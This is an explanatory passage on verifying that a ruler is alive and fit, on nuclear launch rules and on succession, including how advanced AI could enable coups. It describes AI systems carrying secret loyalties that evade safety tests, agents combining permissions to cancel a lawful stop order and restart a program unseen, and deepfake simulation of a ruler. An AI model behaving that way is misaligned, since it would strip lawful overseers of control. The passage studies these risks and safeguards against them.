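Requiring sensors to confirm nuclear explosions before a commander fires can prevent most mistaken launches. Suppose that in 1,000 crises, a nuclear attack cuts him off from his leader ten times and an ordinary breakdown does so 100 times. If he fires whenever he loses contact, he launches 110 times, 100 of them by mistake. If he must also wait for the sensors, and they give a false report in one of every 1,000 breakdowns, he still responds to all ten attacks, but the expected number of mistaken launches falls from 100 to 0.1.

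Kim may be unwilling to accept that safeguard. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, and a conventional missile that killed him would not set off a sensor designed to detect nuclear explosions. A rule that protects against the attack he seems to fear most has to rely on vaguer signs, which is why APLN thinks the law greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation.

The United States once had a similar rule. From 1957 to 1968, its standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, included a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Lyndon Johnson recommended major changes, and he removed much of the automatic element. Better communications and warning systems made it easier for later presidents to take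 back authority they had delegated to commanders.

### The case for reassurance

Nuclear states can check events without relying on public video. The United States compares warnings from two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. A forger would have to falsify the satellite and radar data as well as the video.

The president can also wait. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so the United States could absorb an attack and still respond. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The option to wait is the best answer to the fear that a few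 minutes' delay would be fatal, but a leader who waits risks letting millions of people die while he finds out whether the warning is true. Waiting is also a weaker option for a country with a small arsenal that one attack might destroy.

Governments can also ask each other questions. Milley called his Chinese counterpart around the end of Trump's first term to say that the United States was not planning an attack. Washington and Moscow have a dedicated hotline that carries text, so a cloned voice would be useless on it. But Dumbacher points out that Washington and Beijing have no such line. Their officials would have to rely on more ordinary calls, and an impostor who copied Marco Rubio's voice in 2025 contacted three foreign ministers. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* treats this kind of voice cloning as a reason for urgent international agreement on AI.

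Hotlines are also of limited use when the person at the other end has disappeared. In August 1991 a foreign president who called Moscow could have reached Yanaev, who would have said that Gorbachev was ill. The officers in the guesthouse knew this was false, but the KGB had cut off their telephones.

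## What changes when the state has advanced AI?

Advanced AI could help an inner circle make an incapacitated ruler appear to be governing, because a simulated ruler, unlike a forged photograph, can answer questions. It could also weaken an old check on coups and illegal orders, the need for many people to cooperate. There is no known case of either. Most of the technology for simulating a ruler already exists, but armies and ministries still depend on people to carry out orders.

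### Rule by simulation

Suppose a president is in a coma and the general who commands the capital's garrison insists on speaking to him. The president's aides connect the general to an AI system that imitates the president's voice and can draw on ten years of his letters. It asks after the general's son, turns down his request for more tanks and promises to see him next month.

Current AI systems can probably do each part of the impersonation. They can write in a known person's style, clone a voice from a short recording and animate a face during a live call. Cloned voices have fooled most listeners in experiments, and a fake Ukrainian minister fooled Senator Ben Cardin for part of a video call. But these were brief contacts, and the general may be harder to fool after knowing the president for a decade.

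The table sets out what a simulation could and could not cover. The entries are inferences, since there is no real case to describe.

| Part of the job | What AI can supply | What people must still do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and decrees | Text in the ruler's style | Sign them or enter the ruler's codes | An order the ruler would never give |
| Telephone calls | His voice and fluent answers | Supply recent secrets and decide what to promise | A question about a private memory |
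| Video meetings | A face that responds live | Arrange the call and limit who joins | A request to meet in person |
| Ceremonies and visits | Nothing | Invent excuses | His absence |
| Care of the patient | Very little | Nurse him, guard him and keep visitors out | A nurse or guard who talks |

AI would help the inner circle hide a leader's incapacity partly by reducing the number of people who have to know about it. Suppose ten accomplices each have an independent 2% chance of talking in any month. The chance that all ten stay silent for a year is 0.98^120, or about 9%. If AI replaces four of them, including a speechwriter and a private secretary, the chance rises to 0.98^72, or about 23%.

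However, every conversation gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. If each call carries a 1% risk of exposure, 200 calls in a year would reduce that 23% to about 3%, which is worse than using no simulation, while 20 calls would reduce it only to about 19%. These numbers are invented and assume the risks are independent, but they suggest a sensible inner circle would use the simulation rarely, for the few people it could not put off.

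The deception would be easier if the ruler had let AI answer his messages to save time while he was well. Ministers would already be used to replies that came at all hours and sounded slightly unlike him, so they would see no obvious change when he became incapacitated.

Someone important will eventually expect to meet the leader in person. Doubts about Turkmenistan's president in 2019 ended when he met Russia's prime minister face to face, which software could not have done for him. A war gives a ruler's staff a better excuse to refuse visitors, as it has in Iran, where officials issue written messages in Mojtaba Khamenei's name. But Iran's foreign minister had apparently not even had a telephone call from Khamenei by December 2026, so there is no sign that Khamenei's office is using a simulation of him to reassure its own officials.

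A simulation of the ruler also can't establish what he wants. If his wife and his chief of staff disagree about whom to appoint as defence minister, whoever controls the system decides. If each has a copy, the army may receive two convincing but contradictory phone calls that both appear to come from the president. Woodrow Wilson's circle hid the extent of his illness for well over a year without this technology, partly because very few people controlled access to him and they agreed with one another.

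### The people a coup needs

Seizing a state has always required soldiers to take buildings and officials to keep the government working, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems able to do the work of these soldiers and officials could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy.

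They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. The people who build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that safety tests miss, and exploit that loyalty after the army has adopted the system. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

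An AI system's open loyalty to a ruler matters most when he is incapacitated, because the system may be loyal to his account rather than to him. A bodyguard who loves the president might not obey the president's brother, but an AI system built to obey whoever enters the president's codes would obey the brother if he had them.

Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that automation removes a check on corrupt orders. Without automation, an order such as "Take and hold this island" passes down through many officers, who break it into smaller orders for ships, landing craft and gunners. Each officer can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it, so a corrupt order from the top may not be carried out as given. Automation has begun with "loyal wingman" aircraft, in which one crewed plane directs several drones that have replaced human pilots. If AI systems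 also replaced the officers further up, one person could end up controlling the whole force.

Suppose a plot needs twenty battalions, and each commander has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.7^20, or about 1 in 1,250. If one AI system runs all twenty and has the same 30% chance of refusing, the plotters succeed 70% of the time. With four separate systems running five battalions each, that falls to 24%. This is why the 2025 report recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, although four systems trained in similar ways might all make the same mistake.

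The example exaggerates how well human refusal works, because most coups need far fewer than twenty battalions and officers tend to join the side they expect to win. That habit is also why broadcasts can sway a coup. Automated battalions would not need to guess what the others were about to do, so a coup would probably depend less on a fake video of the president's death and more on possession of his codes.

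### When two people give orders

In another invented case, a president has a stroke at his summer house. The vice president declares herself acting president and orders the army's AI system to protect parliament. The president's chief of staff, who has the president's codes, orders the same system to confine the vice president to her home. The system can verify which account sent each order, but this doesn't show whether the president is conscious or which of the two has the right to command.

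Torges separates these problems. "Integrity of command" means that a force acts only on genuine orders, which cryptography can do much to ensure. "Soundness of command" means checking the orders given at the top, for example by requiring a second person's consent or letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges also recommends "containment", which limits how much of the force any one person or system can direct.

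Torges expects rulers to fund integrity and containment, because both protect their control, but to resist soundness checks, which restrict them. If so, states are likely to be least prepared for the problem that incapacity creates. A president who gives the vice president a second key must share power with her even while he is well. Some rulers won't even name a deputy. Hafez al-Assad, for example, long refused to fill the vice presidency.

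The designers of the army's system would have to choose a rule for disputed authority in advance, and every obvious choice favours somebody.

- *Obey the registered account until someone lawfully changes it.* This favours the chief of staff, who can use the president's codes to remove the vice president's access before she removes his.
- *Stop work until people settle the dispute.* This favours whoever has loyal human troops nearby, and it could leave the country undefended.
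- *Follow a court or another legal authority.* This favours whoever controls that authority, as Zine el Abidine Ben Ali controlled the choice of doctors in Tunisia in 1987.
- *Let the system judge the claims.* This gives an AI system a say in who is president, on the basis of reports that either side may have fabricated.

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) uses a fictional case to show how difficult it is for an AI system to defer to legal authority. A general who commands an automated army corps says that foreign intelligence has compromised the government, and orders the corps to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon. The general also presents a memorandum from the Justice Department's legal office saying that this is lawful. The memorandum arrives through verified channels, but its reasoning seems unsound to the AI system, which does not know that the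 head of the office is an associate of the general. Obeying may help a coup, but refusing would mean putting the system's own reading of the law above that of an official body. The paper also lists a compromised human authority and an unclear chain of command among the cases where ordinary deference fails.

The general's claim that enemies have taken over the government would be more believable if the president were missing. In Davidson's version, the AI system could ask the president whether it's true. If the president can't be reached, the claim is harder to check, and some officers might sincerely believe it.

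### How a lawful successor could be locked out

The identity systems around an army's AI could determine the outcome of a dispute before anyone asks who is president. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) works through a small model of this by hand. In the model, a civilian government has lawfully stopped a dangerous military AI program. Five AI agents run the surrounding services, such as planning, cyber defence and identity checks, and each has limited permissions that look harmless alone. No single agent can restart the program from the normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can.

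In one route, the planning agent marks the program as critical. The cyber-defence agent then detects that the official who ordered the stop is not on the emergency command roster and flags that person as suspicious, which cancels the order. A third agent, which keeps critical services running, restarts the program. The official record still shows the stop in force, so the civilians may not know that the program is running again. The identity agent can also end the flagged official's sessions, which prevents a second attempt to stop the program.

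A vice president who takes over suddenly could look much like an intruder to such a system, because she would be using new authority to give unusual orders in an emergency. Whoever edits the roster could then decide which claimant the system treats as the intruder. Sahoo and Shenk do not apply their model to this case. The model assumes that the stop order is valid, so it does not help to choose between rival presidents.

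Under Sahoo and Shenk's definition of effective control, the vice president would need more than a legal right. She must be able to see what the system is doing, give it an authenticated order, have it carry out the order in time and check the result with evidence that the system did not produce alone. They point out that AI systems can remain fully under human control while the lawful government has lost control of them. A palace faction that competently used the systems to govern in an unconscious president's name would be an example.

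Sahoo and Shenk suggest storing a stop order where agents cannot change it and a security flag cannot cancel it. In their model, this blocks both routes if the safeguard works perfectly. But a controller with an out-of-date copy of the records could still restart the program, and a stricter rule that refuses every unconfirmed restart would sometimes block legitimate defence work. The model contains no learned behaviour, and they ran no experiment, so their work shows that permissions can combine badly but not how often they do.

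### Who may direct these systems now?

Existing rules mostly address the content of an order rather than who is entitled to give it. American officers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but in *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) finds military doctrine less clear about harder cases. If two people claimed to be president and neither claim was obviously false, an order from either would often be one of these harder cases.

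A January 2023 US Defense Department directive told designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive keeps people involved but does not specify which people to obey when the succession is in dispute. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to add safeguards to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, but these are not yet law.

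The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models addresses the problem more directly. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, for much the same reason given in the 2025 report, that such seizures used to need many people's help. Claude should also stop helping and stay passive if there is strong evidence that its chain of authority has been compromised, for instance because someone has stolen the model. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised military model might follow other rules. In a disputed succession, passivity would also favour the side with more human soldiers.

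Having AI systems refuse orders out of loyalty to the law also has downsides, which Davidson discussed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The law may not cover a situation, as the American and Tunisian constitutions once didn't specify who decides that a president is unfit. It can also permit something dangerous. In another of Davidson's scenarios, an AI system receives a fully lawful order to connect the whole automated army to one terminal, which a thief could use as easily as the president. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that countries should want even their adversaries to keep people in control of weapons, and asks whether military AI could allow the kind of disobedience people are capable of.

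### Reasons for doubt

Nobody has yet observed an AI-enabled coup, and much of the argument for taking the danger seriously comes from Forethought. It published Torges's article and Davidson's scenarios as well as the 2025 report, so the first two develop the report's argument more than they independently confirm it. Sahoo and Shenk say that nobody has observed the full sequence they describe, and they leave open whether AI agents already in use could combine their permissions in this way. In the closest incident they cite, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through shared infrastructure, which falls far short of taking control of an army's computers.

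Military personnel already use AI widely, but mostly for help with their work rather than to command units. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service has reached 1.5 million users. That figure does not show that any battalion takes its orders from an AI system.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The paper is about AI that turns against its owners, but part of the argument applies to human plotters, who would also need working weapons and control of territory. However, a chief of staff with the president's codes is already inside the government and has access that a rogue AI would first have to steal.

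Competing agencies are a stronger obstacle. A palace faction that controlled the army's AI system might still face the police, the intelligence service and a presidential guard with systems of their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe, and that a convincing account must explain why the available corrections fail. Separate systems would make a quick takeover less likely, but they could make fighting more likely if each recognised a different president. In Damascus in 1984, Assad had time to confront his brother in person, but the commanders of two automated forces might have less time.

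AI systems also depend on data centres, electricity and networks, and the staff who run them could refuse to cooperate. Some of that protection is weaker than it looks, because cloud software often restarts a halted program automatically unless someone also changes the settings that keep it running, and companies paid to keep services available have a reason to leave that feature on. The staff would also face the same uncertainty as everyone else. An engineer who received contradictory instructions from the president's office and the vice president would have to decide whose account to suspend, probably without having met either of them.

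## What could make proof of life believable?

The most believable proof that a ruler is alive and well usually comes from someone who has met him and has no reason to protect him. Technical checks can expose some forgeries, especially those made by outsiders, but an incapacitated ruler's own staff control the equipment that would certify his videos. Clear rules for replacing a ruler make proof less important, because supporters know what will happen if he is unfit. The rulers in most danger have reasons to refuse both outside witnesses and clear rules.

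### What a signature on a video proves

Suppose a president is recovering from a minor operation and wants to end rumours that he is dead. His press office films him with a camera that attaches a provenance record to the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. As C2PA explains it, the process works roughly like this:

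1. The camera records facts about the video, such as when and on what device someone made it. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed any part of the file.
2. The camera signs the record with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it.
3. If an editor trims the video in compatible software, the software adds the change to the record and signs it again.
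4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

If every check succeeds, the viewer knows which key signed the file and that nobody has altered the file since. C2PA acknowledges that these checks can't show whether the content is true. They also can't show whether the president is healthy or was filmed at gunpoint.

The record may also be incomplete. If an aide uses incompatible software to cut the moment when the president forgets his minister's name, the record may not show the cut, and the next person to sign the video will be vouching for the shortened version.

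A more serious problem is that the palace controls the signing key. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the identity of the signer. If the president were in a coma, his chief of staff could sign a deepfake with that key, and it would pass every check. Plotters who captured the press office could do the same with a fake resignation.

Signatures are more useful against forgers outside the leader's office. The hackers who put a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site in 2022 would probably not have had his office's signing key. If soldiers had been used to seeing signed messages from him, an unsigned order to surrender would have looked suspicious at once.

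Signatures can also help with dates, but only to a limited extent. C2PA (2025) describes a list of trusted time-stamp authorities, services that certify when they received a signature. A time stamp shows that a video already existed at a certain moment. But an aide could sign and stamp a three-year-old recording today, so proof of life needs evidence that the video did not exist before a certain moment.

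A mention of fresh news helps show the earliest time a video could have been made. If the president discusses the result of a football match that ended at nine o'clock and an outside service timestamps the file at ten, someone must have made the video within that hour, though it could still be a deepfake.

Cameras that sign footage as they record it make forgery harder, but they will also sign footage of a screen playing a fake. Their software can fail too. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken.

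Many viewers will never see a provenance record. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that adoption was still inconsistent and that people can strip the record from a file. A battalion commander who receives a copy filmed off a television gets no record unless the video also carries an invisible mark that software can use to find the record elsewhere. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without a record.

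### Watermarks and labelling laws

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, marks AI-generated material rather than certifying real footage. The generator hides a pattern in the picture or sound that people can't notice but matching software can detect. maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool* repeats Google's figure of more than 100 billion marked images and videos. OpenAI adopted the watermark for its images in 2026 and now lists audio as well.

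Watermark checks can settle a case quickly. In October 2026, fact-checkers examined a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a motorway barrier. They uploaded one frame to OpenAI's public checker, which found a SynthID watermark (Lead Stories, *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub*, 2026).

A positive result from an AI-content checker is strong evidence that an AI tool produced the file, but the event shown may still be real. OpenAI says its checker looks for signs that the company's tools "processed" a file, so an aide who used AI to sharpen a genuine photograph of the president might accidentally add a watermark to it. A rival could run a genuine photograph through an AI tool on purpose and then announce that the palace had released an AI image.

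A negative result means much less. OpenAI warns that its checker may find nothing if the file came from an unsupported product or if compression, cropping or other editing damaged the watermark. The checker isn't designed to recognise other companies' output, and Google's Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools. The European Broadcasting Union notes that internet users have made tools meant to remove SynthID. A palace could also run its own generator that adds no watermark.

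In the earlier example of an officer judging a ruler's health, 24 of the 78 reassuring videos were fake once forgery became easy. If careless forgers left a detectable watermark in four of those fakes, 20 of the 74 videos without one would still be fake. Finding no watermark in a video would therefore lower the officer's suspicion of it only from 31% to 27%.

Governments have begun to require marks and labels on AI-generated content. Under the European Union's AI Act, people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have had to label them clearly since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must make the output detectable by machine. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that shows how to comply. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December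 to add machine-readable marks, according to the legal text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The official guidelines' definition of deepfakes covers fake places and events as well as people, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A realistic video of an invented coup in Paris would therefore count. If a teenager made one with a commercial generator, the required mark could help fact-checkers expose it within minutes.

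The law will do much less about forgery by a ruler's own officials. It does not cover AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most of the rulers in these crises govern outside the European Union. Officials willing to fake a president's voice are also unlikely to label the recording. If only honest users label their fakes, viewers may come to trust unlabelled videos too much.

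### Who has met him?

A witness is useful only if he or she would say something different about an unfit ruler. Suppose an officer again thinks there is a 40% chance that the president is incapacitated. The information minister says he has just met the president and found him well. The officer thinks the minister would say this 95% of the time if the president were well and 80% if he were incapacitated, so the officer's estimate of the chance of incapacity falls only to 36%.

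An opposition leader then visits the president and says the same thing. If the officer thinks there is a 70% chance she would admit it if it were true and a 5% chance she would say it if it were false, her statement alone would have reduced his suspicion from 40% to about 5%. She may know no more about medicine than the minister, but she has much less reason to lie for the president.

The table compares kinds of proof on the questions viewers ask about footage, and on whether a ruler hiding from assassins could use them.

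| Proof | Is it genuine? | Is it recent? | Can he govern? | Is he free? | Can he use it in hiding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | If viewers trust the signer | Gives only a latest date | No | No | Yes, without the location |
| Watermark check | Exposes some fakes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mention of fresh news | No | Yes | Very little | No | Yes |
| Unscripted live exchange | Fairly good evidence | Yes | Partly | No | Risky |
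| Independent reporters in the room | Strong evidence | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Very risky |
| Rivals or foreign envoys in the room | Strong evidence | Yes | Partly | Perhaps, if alone with him | Risky |
| Outside doctors | Strong evidence | Yes | Best evidence | Perhaps, if alone with him | Possible in secret |

*A live exchange* is hard to record in advance if the questioner chooses the questions. But AI can now answer live in a cloned voice, so the best questions are ones only the president could answer, such as what he told the general at the general's wedding. Each question works only once, because anyone listening learns the answer. The exchange also convinces the general much more than it convinces people who share no private memories with the president.

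*Independent reporters* bring their own cameras. When North Korean media altered a photo of Kim Jong Il's funeral, the Associated Press could compare it with a picture from an independent camera. Several news organisations with different owners would have to cooperate to fake a meeting they all attended. But reporters usually see the ruler only briefly, in a place his staff have chosen.

Rivals can misjudge a ruler's fitness even after meeting him. The hostile senator who visited Woodrow Wilson in 1919 did so because one bedside conversation could show that Wilson was alive and could talk, but not whether he could do a president's work.

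Doctors can examine memory, attention and movement over several hours. They can also estimate how long the ruler will live, which no video can show. However, Zine el Abidine Ben Ali's takeover in Tunisia shows how much the findings depend on who chooses the doctors. A fairer panel might include one doctor each chosen by the president, parliament and the courts before the president fell ill.

None of these visitors can easily confirm that the ruler is free. A private conversation gives a captive a chance to ask for help, but he may stay silent if the plotters are holding his family. It would be more convincing if he left the building with his visitors and went somewhere he had not told his guards about.

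A ruler who fears assassination has good reason to avoid live broadcasts and announced meetings, but he could still meet one neutral diplomat. His guards could take the diplomat, without a phone, to a temporary location. The two would meet alone and discuss that day's news, and the diplomat would say nothing in public until the ruler had moved. The public would get proof that was a few days old, which is much better than an undated clip.

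The ruler could also release a recording, and his aides could remove the location from its provenance record while keeping the rest. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group doing this with information about the person who filmed a video. Sounds or objects in the ruler's recording might still reveal the location.

Frequent meetings would be more dangerous. If each visit had a 2% chance of revealing the ruler's hiding place, 30 visits would have a 45% chance of revealing it at least once. A hidden ruler therefore does better with one or two witnesses whom many people trust than with a long series of visitors. If his main worry is the army, one respected general might be enough.

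### Who decides that a president is unfit?

Even good medical evidence doesn't settle who may act on it. The US Constitution didn't make this clear, which helped Woodrow Wilson's staff keep him in office. The 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967 after John F. Kennedy's assassination, filled that gap.

A president who expects to be unable to work, for instance during an operation, can temporarily hand over power by writing to the leaders of both chambers of Congress. The vice president then acts as president until the president writes again to take power back.

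The harder case is a president who can't or won't write that letter. The amendment sets out these steps:

1. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet secretaries tell the leaders of both chambers in writing that the president is unable to govern. The vice president immediately becomes acting president. Congress can pass a law giving the cabinet's part to another body.
2. The president can reply in writing that no inability exists. The president then takes back power unless the vice president and a majority of the cabinet object again within four days.
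3. If they object, Congress must decide within 21 days. If it is not in session, it must meet within 48 hours, and the 21 days run from then.
4. The vice president remains in charge only if two-thirds of each chamber agree that the president is unable to govern. Otherwise the president returns to power.

This procedure requires neither video nor a diagnosis. An unconscious president can't send the reply in the second step, so the vice president can govern without proving to the public that the president is in a coma. Aides could forge a reply, but the vice president and cabinet could object, and members of Congress could insist on seeing the president.

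The final vote protects a healthy president from ambitious colleagues, a check Tunisia lacked in 1987. If everyone votes, the president needs only 34 of 100 senators or 146 of 435 representatives to regain power.

The amendment still depends on people being willing to use it. Cabinet secretaries owe their jobs to the president and may protect him, as Wilson's staff did. White House lawyers drafted papers to invoke it after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, but nobody signed them. The involuntary procedure also can't begin if there is no vice president.

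Copying the text into a dictatorship's constitution would achieve less. Ministers and members of parliament there may depend on the ruler, or on a general whose troops have surrounded the building, and their vote can settle a dispute only if the army accepts the result.

### What a named successor changes

A ruler's health matters less to his supporters if they expect to keep their positions after he dies. In the earlier loyalty formula, a general whose president dies has only a W/S chance of keeping his place, the same chance he would have under a rival.

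Suppose the president now names an heir, and the general thinks there is a probability q that the heir would keep him. With h as the president's chance of surviving into the next period, the general's advantage from staying loyal becomes

h + (1 − h)q − W/S.

Suppose W/S is 0.01 and the president has a 50% chance of surviving. A 60% chance that the heir would keep the general then raises the advantage from 0.495 to 0.79. A doubtful video does less damage in this case because the general has less to lose if the president turns out to be dying.

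But the heir may not want to wait. He will gain power when the ruler dies, and his position lets him collect money and allies in the meantime. He may also fear that the ruler will replace him. The political scientist John Herz called this the "crown-prince problem" in 1952. The economist Gordon Tullock later argued that inheritance by the eldest son could reduce it, because a son is young enough to wait for his father to die naturally.

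Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared inheritance by the eldest son with election, usually by nobles choosing within a royal family, and with inheritance by the ruler's oldest brother. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents forced them out or murdered them, or if they died in a civil war.

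| | Eldest son | Election | Oldest brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap to the next ruler | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Dividing the share of monarchs deposed by the average reign gives a rough yearly risk of being deposed of 0.7% under eldest-son succession, 4% for elected monarchs and 6.3% where brothers inherited. The risk was highest where brothers inherited, even though everyone knew who was next. This fits the crown-prince problem, since a brother only a few years younger than the king may never rule if he waits.

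The exact figures depend on how one counts. A standard list of royal dynasties that leaves out most murders and deaths in civil wars gives 8%, 21% and 43%, in the same order. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a succession law only after a new monarch had taken the throne under it and lasted at least a year. This leaves out laws that failed immediately, so new succession laws may have been less effective than the data suggest.

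*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect because it studies monarchs who died naturally, at times their rivals did not choose. Across 28 states and 800 years, successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, but less so where the eldest son inherited. By contrast, calm usually followed the deaths of modern dictators. Parties and government ministries may explain part of the difference, because they give today's elites other ways to agree on a successor.

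An earlier version of Anne Meng's work, summarised in NES's *Anne Meng presented her paper*, found that parent-to-child successions in dictatorships were extremely rare worldwide between 1946 and 2015. It also found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession.

Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African autocracies whose constitutions formally named the vice president as successor were more likely to change leaders peacefully. Meng argues that a vice president has resources that discourage other factions from challenging the succession, whereas a successor without a power base is ineffective. But those resources could also help a vice president remove the president early.

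In *Countering Coups* (2017), Frantz and Stein found that dictators with succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that some ambitious officials prefer to wait their turn when they know how the next leader will be chosen. To check whether calmer countries are simply more likely to have such rules, they also used instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that makes succession rules more likely but affects coups only through those rules. The results depend on that second condition, which is hard to prove.

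A known heir may also reassure the heir's own supporters rather than the ruler's closest colleagues. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that rulers who dominate their regimes help an heir build support outside the inner circle, and that the heir, once in power, pushes aside the old ruler's closest colleagues. If those colleagues expect this, their estimate of q will be low, and naming the heir will do little to keep them loyal.

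### Why rulers at risk refuse

Meng's theory implies that leaders who fear a coup have the most reason to adopt succession rules, because secure leaders don't need them. Sharman (2023) argues the opposite in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*. A secure ruler can reward an ally with the vice presidency and still control him, while a weak ruler may be giving a rival the means to replace him. Officials who lose the contest to become heir may also decide that a coup is their only chance.

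Sharman tested this on about 2,300 yearly observations of autocracies between 1961 and 2006. He trained a computer model to estimate the risk of a successful coup from 23 factors, including the leader's age and the country's income, then compared each country with itself over time. When the estimated coup risk rose by ten percentage points, the chance of having a vice president fell by 3.8 to 5.5 points. That drop is substantial because only a fifth of the observations had a vice president.

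Some countries at high risk of a coup may lack a vice president because soldiers have just suspended the post, rather than because a nervous ruler refused to fill it. El Salvador, one of Sharman's own examples, had a vice president in 1975, but the junta that took power in the coup of October 1979 suspended the office. It filled the post again in December 1980, as the estimated risk of another coup was falling.

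Sharman's finding can be true even if succession rules prevent coups. But if secure rulers adopt these rules more often, some of the safety that other studies attribute to the rules may come from the rulers' existing strength. Keeping the succession open also carries risks. The Lowy Institute argued that by refusing to name a successor, Xi Jinping had strengthened his own authority but pushed China towards a possible succession crisis.

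Rulers have similar reasons to avoid outside doctors. An examination may give a sick ruler's rivals the evidence they need. Even if a ruler is healthy and passes, people will suspect the worst if he refuses the next one. The best time to accept regular examinations is therefore while he is healthy and has nothing to hide, but he probably sees little need for them then.

Robert Mugabe created Zimbabwe's vice presidency in 1987, at the height of his power, and later set possible successors against each other. Sharman argues that this worked only while Mugabe was strong enough to keep them balanced. In 2017 he dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who replaced Mugabe.
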